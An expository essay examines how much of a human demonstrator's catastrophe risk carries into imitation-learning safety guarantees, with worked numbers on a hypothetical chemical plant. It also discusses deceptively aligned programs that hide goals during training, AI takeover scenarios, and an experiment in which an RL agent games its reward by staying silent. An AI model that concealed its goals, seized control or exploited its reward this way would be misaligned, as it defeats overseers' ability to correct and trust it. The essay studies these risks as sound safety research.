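# The Safe-Demonstrator Assumption: How Much Human Risk an Imitating AI Inherits

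## What an imitation guarantee promises, and the human risk inside it

In imitation learning, a program learns how to act from records of a person acting, rather than from rules or a score. Researchers have proved for some of these programs that if the person would seldom cause a particular disaster, the program will seldom cause it either. These results appeal to people who work on AI accidents because the program mostly avoids whatever the person avoids, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as a disaster. But if the person sometimes causes disasters, the program may too, and the proofs contain no figure for how often the person does so. The safe-demonstrator assumption is that this human rate is zero, or low enough for the program to count as safe.

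At an imaginary chemical plant, an operator controls the pressure in a reactor. About ten times an hour she reads the gauges and opens a valve, closes one or leaves things alone. The company records what she sees and does, and trains a program on the records until it can do her job. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) calls a person in her position the demonstrator and the program the imitator. Each follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every action based on what has happened so far. The operator's policy includes probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent. At the same gauge reading, she might vent the reactor on nine days out of ten. A catastrophe at this plant is a release of toxic gas that reaches the town.

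Developers of the leading AI systems of 2026 train them first by imitation, mostly of human-written text, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things out and training strengthens whatever scores well. Guarantees about pure imitators therefore do not apply directly to those systems. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) noted that reinforcement learning after imitation can introduce catastrophic behaviour.

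### A bound that moves with the operator

Write B for the release of gas, or for any other event one would rather not see. A relative guarantee has the form

P(B, with the imitator at the panel) ≤ f( P(B, with the operator at the panel) ),

where f is a rising function that the proof supplies. In the simplest case f just multiplies. Suppose a program ranks the operator's usual actions by how much product they yield and then picks at random from the top tenth (the name for this design is a quantilizer). It picks any given action at most ten times as often as she would, so for a single decision f(p) = 10p.

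*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* (2024) contains a bound from which one can work out an f that depends on the amount of data. Behaviour cloning is the plainest kind of imitation: out of a list of candidate policies, choose the one that gives the highest probability to what the demonstrator actually did. Let the list have |Π| policies, the operator's own among them, and let the company have records of n shifts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

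D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

D is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of shift outcomes under the imitator and under the operator. For two distributions P and Q, D² is the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all outcomes x. Grouping outcomes cannot increase this distance, so it is still at most D when the outcomes are grouped into "release" and "no release". The imitator's chance of a release in a shift is therefore at most (√p + D)², where p is the operator's chance.

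With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and ten years of records at three shifts a day (10,950 shifts), D² is about 0.0031. The bound is then 0.31% per shift if the operator is flawless, and 2.4% if the operator causes a release in 1% of shifts. With a hundred times as many records, the two bounds would fall to 0.003% and 1.1%, because more data push D towards zero but don't change p.

Cohen and colleagues prove a much looser bound f for an environment that never resets, where one early mistake can change everything after it. This f still goes to zero as p does, but slowly, and they claim in their abstract only that their imitator is relatively "safe".

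One can also write the comparison as a difference. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a program that may query a mentor, their word for the demonstrator. They define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe minus the program's chance, and they prove that under certain conditions regret goes to zero as T grows. They also write that the total probability of catastrophe should go to zero, which follows only if the mentor's does. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step and T is a million, she has about a 37% chance of getting through, and a program with zero regret has about a 63% chance of catastrophe. For much larger T, the mentor's chance of getting through is close to zero, so every program, however reckless, has almost no regret.

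In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove that oddity by comparing the logarithms of the two chances, so the ratio of the chances must now approach one. The agent is still measured against the mentor. The paper explicitly allows her to be suboptimal, and Plaut and colleagues note in a footnote that their assumption that her policy belongs to a known class implies nothing about how well she performs.

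An absolute guarantee, by contrast, sets a fixed limit on harm, such as at most one release in ten thousand years, regardless of what a person would have done. Saunders and colleagues aimed at an absolute standard, though they tested it by experiment and proved no theorem. They count a learning program as safe if it never takes a catastrophic action during training, meaning one that a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. In three Atari games, a person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours and blocked such actions, and a second program then learned to do the blocking. There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life was the catastrophe, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. That result fails the absolute standard, though it would have met a standard based on a human player who lost lives just as often.

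An AI guaranteed to be "no worse than the human" may be only as safe as that human. Suppose operators at one plant cause a release every ten thousand years, and operators at another cause one every five years. A perfect copy of the operators would meet the guarantee at both plants, but people living beside the second would be no safer than before.

### How safe the operator has to be

The strictest version of the safe-demonstrator assumption is that the demonstrator never takes a catastrophic action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes this of its demonstrator, which it calls an "advisor". It defines a trap as a state that permanently reduces the value the program can obtain, and requires that in every state the advisor give probability zero to every action that enters a trap. An operator who would open the wrong valve once in a billion readings does not meet this requirement.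 An accident that no choice of action could have made less likely does not violate it, because the definition compares each action with the best one available. This strong assumption lets the program learn a lot from little evidence, because if it knows that the advisor sometimes takes an action in a given state, it knows that the action is safe there.

We can relax this assumption and let the operator cause a catastrophe with some small probability, which is the version that fits the result of Cohen and colleagues. How small the probability has to be depends on f. If f(p) = 10p and the town will tolerate one chance in a hundred million per decision, the operator's own chance of causing a catastrophe can be at most one in a billion. If f goes to zero slowly, her chance has to be far lower than that, and the proof alone does not ensure that it is.

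One can instead bound the demonstrator's expected harm, which is the sum of the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Alongside their main measure, Plaut and colleagues consider a version of regret that sums over steps instead of multiplying, which they interpret as the "total amount of irreversible damage". Much of the older theory also uses expectations. Cohen and colleagues summarise a 2010 result of Syed and Schapire as showing that if a classifier guesses the demonstrator's actions with error rate ε, the resulting imitator's expected value is within the order of √ε of the demonstrator's.

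These versions are not interchangeable. A small probability p of a release limits expected harm only if damage has a ceiling H, in which case the expected harm is at most pH. Conversely, if the expected harm is h, the probability of damage of size H or more is at most h/H. For example, one operator might have a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs $1 million, and another a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the town at a cost of $10 billion. Both have an expected harm of $10,000 a year, so a guarantee in terms of expected harm does not distinguish between them. They are equally good people to copy if the designers care only about average cost, but not if the designers also care about the town surviving.

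### One record, several rates

Every version except the strictest needs a baseline rate, and a figure such as "one in a million" is meaningless without a unit, a reference class and conditions. The unit is what the rate is measured per, such as a decision, an hour or a year. The reference class is whose rate it is, which could be the average operator, a careful one or the particular operator at the panel. The conditions are the circumstances under which people gathered the record.

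Suppose the imaginary plant has run for ten years with one operator always at the panel, and ten operators have shared that time equally. There have been two releases, both with the same operator at the panel and both while the reactor was starting up after maintenance. These startups took 400 hours in total.

| What one counts | Releases | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2 | 10 | 0.2 per year |
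| Shifts | 2 | 10,950 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per shift |
| Hours | 2 | 87,600 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Decisions | 2 | 876,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per decision |
| Start-up hours only | 2 | 400 | 5 × 10⁻³ per hour |
| Hours of the one operator | 2 | 8,760 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| Hours of the other nine | 0 | 78,840 | none observed |

The top four rows give the same risk in four units. It sounds safer as two in a million per decision than as a release every five years. The choice of unit matters for real data too. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, reports that a game-playing program attempted a forbidden move in Pong about once in 100,000 frames, which is also about once in 100 games.

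The start-up row matters more to an imitator. An hour of start-up is about 220 times as dangerous as the average hour. If the company installs a faithful copy of its operators at a new site that spends 400 hours a year starting up, it should expect about two releases a year there instead of one every five years. The policy is the same, but the average rate also depended on the original operators' timetable.

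The reference class depends first on whose records the company used. A program that learns from the pooled records copies a mixture of ten people, including the unlucky or careless one. An average over a mixed class can hide large differences within it. Evans reports that self-driving cars in 2016 covered 2 miles per human intervention for Mercedes, 246 for Nissan and 5,128 for Google, so a single figure for "self-driving cars" would not have described any of the three.

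Carefulness also varies within one person. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) makes it an explicit variable in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants from what the person does. Given information about how careful the human was being, the method could distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones. But the test was a simple grid world in which the human typed in a degree of carefulness. The paper left inferring carefulness from a person's actual behaviour to future work, and the records of a real plant would not include a carefulness rating.

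### When the record shows no accidents

The last row of the table has a zero in it, and it would be convenient to conclude that the nine other operators are safe. A zero does set a limit on their rate, and the limit is easy to derive. Suppose each trial ends in catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

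(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any larger p would have produced at least one catastrophe more than 95% of the time. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it is already decent at n = 30, where it gives 0.1 and the exact limit is 0.095.

If each of the 78,840 hours worked by the nine operators combined counts as a trial, the upper limit on their release rate is 3/78,840, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Those hours add up to nine years, so the limit is one release every three years, which is higher than the whole plant's rate of one every five. The clean record therefore does not show that the nine are safer than average. If all ten operators had been equally dangerous, nine years would have passed without a release about 17% of the time. The calculation also makes the nine look safer than the evidence supports, because they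 were separated from the tenth after it was known who had the accidents.

Medicine uses the rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and that regulators now require it. One can also apply it to subgroups, but as the plant example shows, a narrower class describes the person better and comes with less exposure, so the limit rises. The same article mentions a paradox, that the rule can assign an effect nobody has seen a higher frequency than it really has. This is normal for an upper limit, and it is a reason not to quote 3/n as an estimate of the operators' rate. The figure marks how high that rate could be even though the record shows no incidents.

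It also assumes that any catastrophe would have been recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, lists two questions to ask about any report of zero events: how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. For the plant, n in the formula already covers the second question, but the formula has to be adjusted for the first. If the gas sensors catch only half of all releases, 3/n is the limit on the rate of detected releases, and the limit on the true rate is 6/n, or two releases every three years.

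## What the theorems require of the demonstrator

Suppose the plant's managers could show that their operator causes a release once in a million decisions. Whether that is good enough depends on which theorem they rely on. Kosoy's proof works only if the human never makes a fatal mistake. The other proofs below hold for reckless people as well as careful ones, and how safely the operator acts matters only for concluding that the program is safe. Several of them also have requirements unrelated to carefulness, such as that she act the same way whether or not a program has been running the reactor for the past hour.

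### A program that copies only what it is sure of

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2022 starts from a list of models of the operator, each of which is a complete policy. The designers give each model a prior weight, which is their judgement, before any data, of how likely that model is to be the accurate one. The weights add up to one. Whenever the operator acts, the program multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to her action, then rescales the weights to add up to one again. These updated weights are the posterior. They don't change when the program acts alone, because its own actions carry no information about her.

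Next the program narrows the list to a top set of models. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the designers. The program then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one because the models disagree. The program queries the operator with the remaining probability, and she then acts herself.

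Here is one such step, with three models and α = 0.05. Opening the feed valve would cause a release.

| | Weight | Vent | Hold | Open feed valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Model 2 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Program acting alone | | 0.60 | 0.099 | 0 |

The program ignores model 3 because its weight, 0.01, is below the 0.05 needed to enter the top set. The probabilities in the bottom row sum to 0.699, so the program queries the operator with probability 0.301. It never opens the feed valve by itself, because model 2 assigns that action a probability of zero. If model 1 is accurate, the operator opens the valve one time in a thousand. A release can then happen only through a query, with probability 0.301 × 0.001, or about 0.0003, so it is less likely at this step than if the operator were acting alone. But if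 model 2 is accurate and has dropped out of the top set, leaving only model 1, the program would open the valve one time in a thousand, although the operator never would.

Theorem 2 of the paper limits the chance of that. Let w be the prior weight of the accurate model. The probability that this model ever drops out of the top set, at any time in an unlimited future, is at most α/w. Theorem 1 limits the queries. If θ is the probability of a query at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

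s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The program may go on querying for ever, but less and less often. Both limits depend on w, which the designers don't know, because if they could already tell which model was accurate they would not need an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, and concede that they have no general guidance on how to estimate w.

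All of this assumes that the accurate model is on the list. A model that is right about how the operator handles 999,999 readings but wrong about the millionth does not meet this requirement, and the millionth may be the one with the release. Cohen and colleagues accept that in many contexts no computational model will match a real person exactly. They think it plausible, but don't prove, that if the best approximation on the list seldom produces some bad event, the imitator will seldom produce it either.

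The main safety result, Theorem 5, adds a premise called fairness. The consequences of an action must not depend on whether the program or the operator took it, and the operator's own behaviour must not depend on which of them took the earlier actions. A real plant could easily violate both conditions. A maintenance crew might double-check valves that a colleague has moved but trust the ones moved by the program. An operator whom the program consults only twice a day might lose practice, or assume that the program has already checked the gauges. She was safe when the company made its records, but the theorem assumes that she behaves the same way after the program has taken over most of her work.

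Nowhere does the proof assume that she is safe to begin with.

### What the bounds come to in numbers

The formulas and settings that follow are from the 2022 paper, but the arithmetic is not.

At any single decision, the operator has some probability P of making a catastrophic choice, whatever has happened before. While the accurate model is in the top set, the program makes that choice alone with probability at most P, because it uses the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to the choice, which can't exceed the accurate model's. With probability θ the program queries her instead, and she makes the choice with probability P. The total is therefore at most (1 + θ)P, and so at most 2P. The total can come very close to 2P. If the models in the top set all agreed about the catastrophic choice and disagreed completely about everything else, the program would make that choice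 alone with probability P and query her the rest of the time, for a total of 2P − P².

If the accurate model has dropped out, nothing limits the program, so the full bound is

2P + α/w.

With P = 10⁻⁶ and α/w = 10⁻³, the bound is 0.001002. The operator accounts for about a five-hundredth of it, so replacing her with someone who never errs would lower it only to 0.001. The designers could shrink the other term by choosing a smaller α, but reducing α/w to 2 × 10⁻⁶, to match the operator's contribution, would mean dividing α by 500, and the limit s on the queries would grow by a factor of 125 million. However, α/w covers the program's whole life, so this term stays at 10⁻³ over a million decisions while the operator's contribution accumulates.

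Theorem 5 deals with long runs. Let p be the chance that the catastrophe happens somewhere in t decisions if the operator makes all of them, and r the chance that it happens with the program in charge and the accurate model always in the top set. For any complete history of the run, the program is more likely to produce it than the operator by at most the product of the factors (1 + θ) along the way. The logarithm of that product is at most the sum of the θs. Theorem 1 limits the sum of θ³, but only on average over all histories, and a rare catastrophe might consist of exactly those histories in which the program keeps on querying. The proof has to allow for this, and arrives at

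r ≤ p · exp( (t²s / r)^(1/3) ).

Solving for r gives the theorem as Cohen and colleagues state it:

r ≤ t²s / [ ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) ]³.

As p goes to zero the bound does too, but only about as fast as 1/(ln 1/p)³.

Cohen and colleagues test the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. There are 17 actions (sixteen combinations of features, and doing nothing), α is 10⁻¹⁴, and a run lasts 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps. The bad event is a client quitting, which happens if the recommendations clearly stop matching the client's tastes.

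Assume that all the models have equal prior weight. Then α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is excellent. But s is about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰, and (t²s)^(1/3) is about 6.15 × 10¹⁹. Putting r = 1 into the inequality shows that the bound falls below 1 only if p is less than

e^(−6.15 × 10¹⁹),

a decimal with more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the point. For any larger p, the theorem allows the program to lose a client with certainty. In a run this short, a cruder argument does better. Each factor (1 + θ) is at most 2, so r is at most 2ᵗ times p. Since 2³²⁷⁶⁸ is about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴, the employee's own rate still has to be below about 10⁻⁹⁸⁶⁴. Theorem 5 would overtake the crude bound only in runs of more than 10⁵⁰ steps.

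These are worst-case bounds, not predictions. When Cohen and colleagues ran the example with 20 random seeds, the imitator queried the employee about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. The bounds are loose because they allow for the program making the catastrophe more likely at every uncertain step. But a program that makes some histories more likely has to make others less likely, and nothing in the example directs the increase towards the bad ones. A guarantee is still useful because it covers untested cases. Cohen and colleagues remark that humans "keep most truly devastating events below even a 1% chance", but in a run of this size their theorem gives no protection at 1%, or even at one in a trillion.

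A rate of exactly zero does carry over from the operator to the program. If the operator never produces a certain history, the right-hand side is zero whatever the other factor is, so the program never produces it either, as long as the accurate model stays in the top set. In the travel agency, this would leave only the 5 × 10⁻⁹.

A small nonzero rate can also give a useful bound if we assume more about the human. Suppose that in every situation, including those she would never have let arise, her chance of setting off the catastrophe at the next step is at most P. The program's chance at each step is then at most 2P, and over t steps the total is at most 2Pt + α/w. With P = 10⁻⁹ and the travel agency's other numbers, that is about 7 in 100,000. Theorem 5 gives no useful bound for the same human because it uses only her overall record along the paths she herself would follow. A program that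 acts a little differently may reach situations she avoids, and her record doesn't show what she would do there. The stronger assumption covers those situations, but it is very hard to meet, because in some situations at a real plant it is already too late for any operator to have a small chance of a release.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state she must give probability greater than ε to some action that is best in the long run. The paper calls an advisor who meets both conditions ε-sane. Since ε can be small, an ε-sane advisor may be mediocre at her job.

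In return, Kosoy proves that the program's regret goes to zero as its horizon lengthens, if the other parameters are set suitably. This is stronger than a comparison with the advisor, because regret is measured against the best possible policy. An operator who usually runs the reactor badly but never makes a fatal mistake could therefore train a program that runs it well.

The algorithm works with a finite set of hypotheses, each of which combines a theory of how the plant responds to actions with a theory of how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals the program draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for it. Before taking an action, the program checks every hypothesis it has not discarded as too improbable. If any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action in that state, the program delegates the decision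 to her. Otherwise it takes the action. The true hypothesis is almost certainly among the remaining hypotheses, so the advisor really might take the action herself, and under Kosoy's premise that makes the action safe.

The check tests only whether the operator's probability of taking an action is zero, so a one-in-a-billion chance of a slip is enough to defeat it. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a bypass valve at the plant. Under the first, opening it permanently raises output, and the operator often does so. Under the second, opening it wrecks the reactor, and she would do so only by a one-in-a-billion slip. That small chance is enough for the second hypothesis to violate Kosoy's premise. The program initially gives each hypothesis probability one half. With probability one half, it draws the first hypothesis, whose best policy is to open the valve. It then runs the check, finds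 a probability above zero under both hypotheses, and opens the valve. If the second hypothesis is true, the risk of wrecking the reactor is one in a billion with the operator and one in two with the program. If her probability of opening the valve under that hypothesis had been exactly zero, the program would have delegated.

Leaving the slip out of the hypotheses doesn't repair this. Suppose the pessimistic hypothesis now gives the operator zero probability of opening the bypass, and opening it wrecks the reactor only one time in ten. During a delegated step she opens it by mistake, and the reactor is undamaged. The pessimistic hypothesis ruled out her action, so the program drops that hypothesis, treats the bypass as harmless, and begins to use it routinely.

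Cohen and colleagues' imitator would handle the one-in-a-billion slip much better because it copies how often she takes each action. At a single step, it would open the valve at most about twice in a billion times, apart from the α/w term. But it would also copy her mediocre way of running the reactor. Kosoy's program can outperform the advisor because it can always take an action that she takes only occasionally, which is also why her rare mistakes are so dangerous.

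### A mentor as the standard

Plaut and colleagues (2024) do not require the human mentor to be safe, since their regret only compares the program with the mentor. At the plant's ten decisions an hour, 10,000 rounds take about six weeks. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 per round has a 0.37 probability of avoiding it in all 10,000 rounds, and so does a program with zero regret. To raise that probability to 0.99, the mentor would need a risk of about one in a million per round.

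Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of their bound depends on the quality of the mentor. They say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is "almost always safe" over the whole period, and that where no such person exists, it may be better not to build the application. They therefore assume a safe human in their advice on using the theorem, but not in the theorem itself.

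Their regret bound is most informative over very long periods, but the longer the period, the safer the mentor has to be. The bound shrinks as the number of rounds, T, grows, roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this expression reaches 0.01 when T is a million. For the mentor to have a 99% chance of surviving a million rounds, her risk per round must be about 10⁻⁸. With ten features, T must be 10⁴², and her risk per round must be about 10⁻⁴⁴. These are again worst cases, and a real program may learn much faster.

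A perfectly safe mentor would not be enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the mentor's policy, any program whose query rate goes to zero has a worst-case regret that goes to one. For example, a gauge might read from 0 to 1, with its scale divided into very many narrow bands. In each band, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a slight risk, and knowing the safe action in one band doesn't help predict it in the next. The mentor always knows which action is safe. A program that seldom asks never learns about most of the bands and guesses wrong in a fair share of them, so the slight risks add up over time to near-certain catastrophe.

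Two conditions rule such cases out. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn (the class must have finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, which measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers it can fit). Her policy must also allow "local generalization", meaning that using her action from one situation in a similar one is nearly as safe as doing what she would do there. In an X-ray example from Plaut and colleagues (2025), advice about a 3 mm spot should be almost as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If it isn't, the two cases were not really similar, and their description needs more detail.

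In both papers the mentor's policy is also a fixed rule that gives one action for each situation. The operator who vents on nine days out of ten at the same gauge reading doesn't fit this, and neither does anyone who makes random slips. When a situation looks unfamiliar, the papers' algorithms query the mentor and store the situation with her action. Later they count a proposed action as familiar if they have stored the same action for a nearby situation, so a stored slip may let a similar mistake pass the check meant to stop it.

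The 2025 paper covers ordinary reward as well as catastrophe, in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Under similar conditions, the program's average regret per step, meaning the reward it loses relative to the mentor, goes to zero, and so does its rate of queries. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with Kosoy's result, which requires a mentor who takes only safe actions but can then reach the best possible reward. Their own result doesn't require the mentor's actions to be safe, but it guarantees only that the program will do about as well as the mentor. They give the example of an environment in which the first choice leads permanently to "Heaven" or "Hell". Regret is close to its maximum if the mentor goes to Heaven and the program to Hell, but it is zero if the program follows the mentor to Hell.

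### Optimizing within what a person would do

A program that only imitates a person won't do the job much better than that person. One compromise is to let the program pursue a score but limit how far it departs from human behaviour. That limit determines how much the program can magnify the human's risk.

The quantilizer, which Taylor investigated in 2016, has the simplest bound. If it draws from the best-scoring fraction q of the operator's behaviour and costs are never negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times hers. This holds for any such cost, including one that nobody has thought of. The bound grows in proportion to her expected cost. If q is 0.1, as in the earlier example, and her expected cost is $20,000 a year instead of the $10,000 that the managers believed, the bound rises from $100,000 to $200,000. However, the factor applies each time the program draws, so with the same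 q, a program that quantilizes afresh at each of three successive decisions can multiply the probability of a bad sequence by a thousand.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a cap that developers place on the KL divergence between a language model's policy and a base policy when they train the model by reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average evidence an observer would gain, from watching the model act, that it was following its own policy rather than the base policy. It is measured in nats, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

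Ideally the base policy would be that of a trusted human. In the paper, "trusted" means only that the human can be relied on to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue; she may be unreliable in other ways. But developers have only a model that predicts the human's policy, and Cohen and colleagues show that using this model instead can undo the protection. If she would never do X, a good predictor that has seen limited data still gives X some small probability. A policy that occasionally does X can then have a very small KL divergence from the predictor but an infinite one from her policy.

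A more worrying theorem covers an idealized predictor that considers every computable model and favours simple ones. Once something happens that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum score with only a modest KL divergence from the predictor, however safe the human was. The size of that divergence depends on how simply the new event and the score can be described, and it grows only extremely slowly with more training data. The predictor still assigns some probability to the human starting to behave in a simple, high-scoring way in the new circumstances, and the optimizer exploits this.

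In an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, it moved partway towards the same behaviour. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to one, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They do not claim that this fully confirms the theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. But the experiment does show an optimizer using up its budget on something the people in the data would hardly ever have done.

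The remedy is to use the cautious imitator of 2022 as the base policy. As long as the accurate model is in the top set, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does, so a program within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the human. If the human gives X zero probability, so does every program that stays within a finite budget. The paper therefore concludes only that the method could prevent X if the demonstrators never attempt it.

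Even a small probability that the human attempts X matters a great deal here. If that probability is p over the period that the budget covers, raising it to certainty uses ln(1/p) nats. For p = 10⁻⁶, that is 13.8 nats, so a budget of 20 nats allows certainty and a budget of 10 allows a probability of about 76%. With the 10-nat budget, a person a thousand times safer (p = 10⁻⁹) lowers the allowed probability only to about 52%. The optimizer may have no reason to do X, but designers impose such a limit because they suspect that the score will sometimes reward the wrong thing.

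### The premises side by side

The last column of the table takes a human who is very safe but not perfectly so.

| Result | What it needs of the human | If her rate is small but not zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | An accurate model of her is on the list, and she acts the same whoever took the earlier actions. No safety premise. | For one decision, risk is at most 2P + α/w. Over a long run the general bound can exceed 1 and so guarantee nothing. |
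| Kosoy, 2019 | She never enters a trap, and takes a best long-run action with probability above ε. | The proof fails. The program may treat a trap as safe and enter it far more often than she would. |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | She follows a fixed rule from a learnable class, and her actions carry over safely to similar situations. No safety premise. | The program's survival approaches hers, such as 0.37 over 10,000 rounds at a risk of one in 10,000 per round. |
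| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Much the same as in 2024. | The program's average reward approaches hers, including what she loses through permanent mistakes. |
| Quantilizers | Her expected cost is low, and the program samples from her actual behaviour. | Expected cost is at most 1/q times hers for each draw. |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | She never attempts the outcome in question, and the base policy is the cautious imitator. | With a budget of 10 nats, a one-in-a-million chance can grow to about 76%. |

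## The case that humans are safe enough to copy

Most of the theorems above give assurance only if the human's own rate of catastrophe is very low. For human extinction, that rate seems very low, because nobody has ever caused it and hardly anybody wants to. Cohen and Hutter (2025) base an argument about AI on this observation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They are two of the three designers of the 2022 cautious imitator, but their argument here is informal.

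They conclude that a very advanced program trained to imitate humans is very unlikely to gain total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then cause or allow human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that if someone did, "very few humans would accept human extinction". A program that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very bad imitation of a human and easy to distinguish from one. Training makes an imitator harder to distinguish from a human, so an advanced imitator should not behave like that.

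Cohen and Hutter use this argument to place the burden of proof on anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction. That person has to explain, step by step, how training towards a safe target could miss it so badly.

### Six ways the copy might fail

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper answering six explanations of that kind. One, which they attribute to Krueger, is that "do this in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a human would". A program that favours simple rules might learn the simpler one, and the best possible way of doing almost anything might begin with taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a program clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to notice that the people in its data never try to. For example, people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't try to take over the world to make sure the wording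 is right.

Another explanation is that a program imitating human writing might come to treat its own output as a story about a superintelligence that kills everyone, and continue the story. The reply is that a human author can describe such a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out, so an imitation of the author's writing wouldn't contain a working plan either.

Cohen and Hutter give their longest answer to deceptive alignment, the explanation in which part of the program has goals of its own and understands that it is in training. That part would behave like a human during training so that training left it unchanged, then pursue its goals after release. Cohen and Hutter doubt that it would form the necessary beliefs, because it has never seen its choices affect anything outside the computation. They also argue that its only useful job during training is to approve the predictions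 of whichever part models the human, and as they put it, "A rock could do that." Training should therefore tend to replace it with something that always approves. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, and that it gets more complicated if the same parameters both model the human and approve the predictions.

They deal with the other three more quickly:

- A part that directs the program's attention might decide that controlling humanity would improve its predictions. They reply that its choices have only ever affected a computation, so the simplest model it could form of them involves no effects on Earth.
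- A part that simulates human planning might act on its own plans. They reply that computing a plan does not carry it out.
- The program might conclude that intelligent beings elsewhere had broadcast its training data and would later slip in harmful "mistakes". They reply that the same hypothesis is simpler without the beings.

If all six replies work, the program will behave like the people it copies, and its safety will depend on whether the two premises about humans are true.

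### A household that polices the world

Cohen (2019) made an earlier form of the argument in a blog post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, and its comments. He proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, video and audio, and recording what they type until a program can reproduce their behaviour. The people should be happy and earnestly try to follow instructions. Many copies of the program, running much faster than human thought, might then form a "singleton", a single power able to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Cohen wrote that this seemed "pretty safe" to him, if it could be done.

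Cohen defended the idea in the comments much as the later paper does. The program would consider the hypothesis that the people in the house were superhuman planners pursuing some goal. That hypothesis predicts that they will take over the world. They don't, so the program would drop it at once, leaving only hypotheses in which the planner is as weak, lazy and cautious as a human. Cohen was also not very worried about small errors in copying the household's values, because complete indifference to human life would be a very large error.

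However, the plan works only if the imitators together are powerful enough to police the world. No household has ever had that power, so the recordings would show no one using it. One commenter objected that humans are reasonably benign while they have little power compared with others, and expected the imitators to become a clique hostile to actual humans.

### Having the means and using them

It helps to split the risk in two. Let M be the event that someone gains total control over humanity, and U the event that this person then causes or allows extinction. Then

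P(M and U) = P(M) × P(U | M).

The premise that nobody has ever gained total control concerns P(M), the chance of having the means. The premise that very few people would accept extinction concerns P(U | M), the chance of using them. If either probability is tiny, so is their product. But P(M) depends on a person's circumstances as well as her character, because most people could not take over the world however much they wanted to. Training copies only her policy, and whoever deploys the program chooses its circumstances.

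The product also covers only one route to extinction. A laboratory worker who accidentally released an engineered virus might kill everyone without ever controlling anyone, and neither premise makes that unlikely. Nor do the premises limit smaller catastrophes. People have started wars that killed tens of millions, so a faithful imitator might start one too. A tyrant could conquer the world and keep its inhabitants alive without violating the premise about accepting extinction, so only the difficulty of conquest makes that outcome unlikely. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators would probably not cause extinction, so these cases limit the argument's scope but do not show a mistake in it.

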